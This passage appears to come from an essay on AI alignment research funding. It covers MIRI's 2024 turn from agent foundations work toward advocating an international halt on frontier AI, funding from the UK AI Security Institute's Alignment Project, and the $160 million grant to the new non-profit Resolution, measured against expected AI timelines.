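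In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI (2024) said it now had more hope of international agreements to halt frontier AI development "for a very long time". In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave and continue independently. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, doubted that its work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

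Some people disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, thought research remained MIRI's greater strength over the medium to long term. A reader of the June announcement pointed out that a halt is useful because it gives people time to do something, and asked why MIRI would stop supporting research it might need during one. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations. So time was only part of the reason for the change. Soares and Yudkowsky also think humans should become more intelligent, for instance through brain uploading, before attempting alignment at all.

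The reader's objection is partly right, because MIRI's campaign and the work it dropped support each other. If governments agree to a long halt to AI development, transformative AI is more likely to arrive late, which makes slow theoretical research more valuable. Other funders could still pay for that research, and several commenters thought an independent team would find it easier to get funding.

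MIRI has since raised substantial sums for its new work. Its winter fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, short of a $6 million target, and it then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). MIRI (2025) had expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and budgeted around $8 million for 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, much of it on governance.

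Public money for alignment research grew over the same period. The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced a global fund of over £15 million on 30 July 2025. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and supported 60 projects in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The government justified the fund by saying that AI systems could become hard to predict or control as they grow more capable unless alignment research keeps making progress, but it gave no date by which the research had to succeed.

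The government planned a second round for that summer. In *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A single round of funding helps projects that take a year or two, but a theorist planning fifteen years of work needs some confidence that the money will continue.

The largest recent commitment is a philanthropic grant to Resolution, a non-profit that researchers from the institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded in June 2026 under the name Sequent. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reports their reason as "alignment is not on track". The grant consists of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, called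 it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The full $160 million is twenty times MIRI's planned budget for 2026.

Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, five to ten times the eight people counted in agent foundations organisations in 2025. It plans to invest heavily in automated research, and argues that theory makes automation easier because a proof can rule out bad directions faster than many experiments. MIRI responded to short timelines by giving up on most theory because it would take too long, while Resolution hopes AI will make theory much faster. If AI can't do that, most of the theory's value will again depend on transformative AI arriving late. Under its hiring plan, Resolution would reach full size around the middle of 2028, only about six months before Kokotajlo's median date for AI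 better than any human expert.
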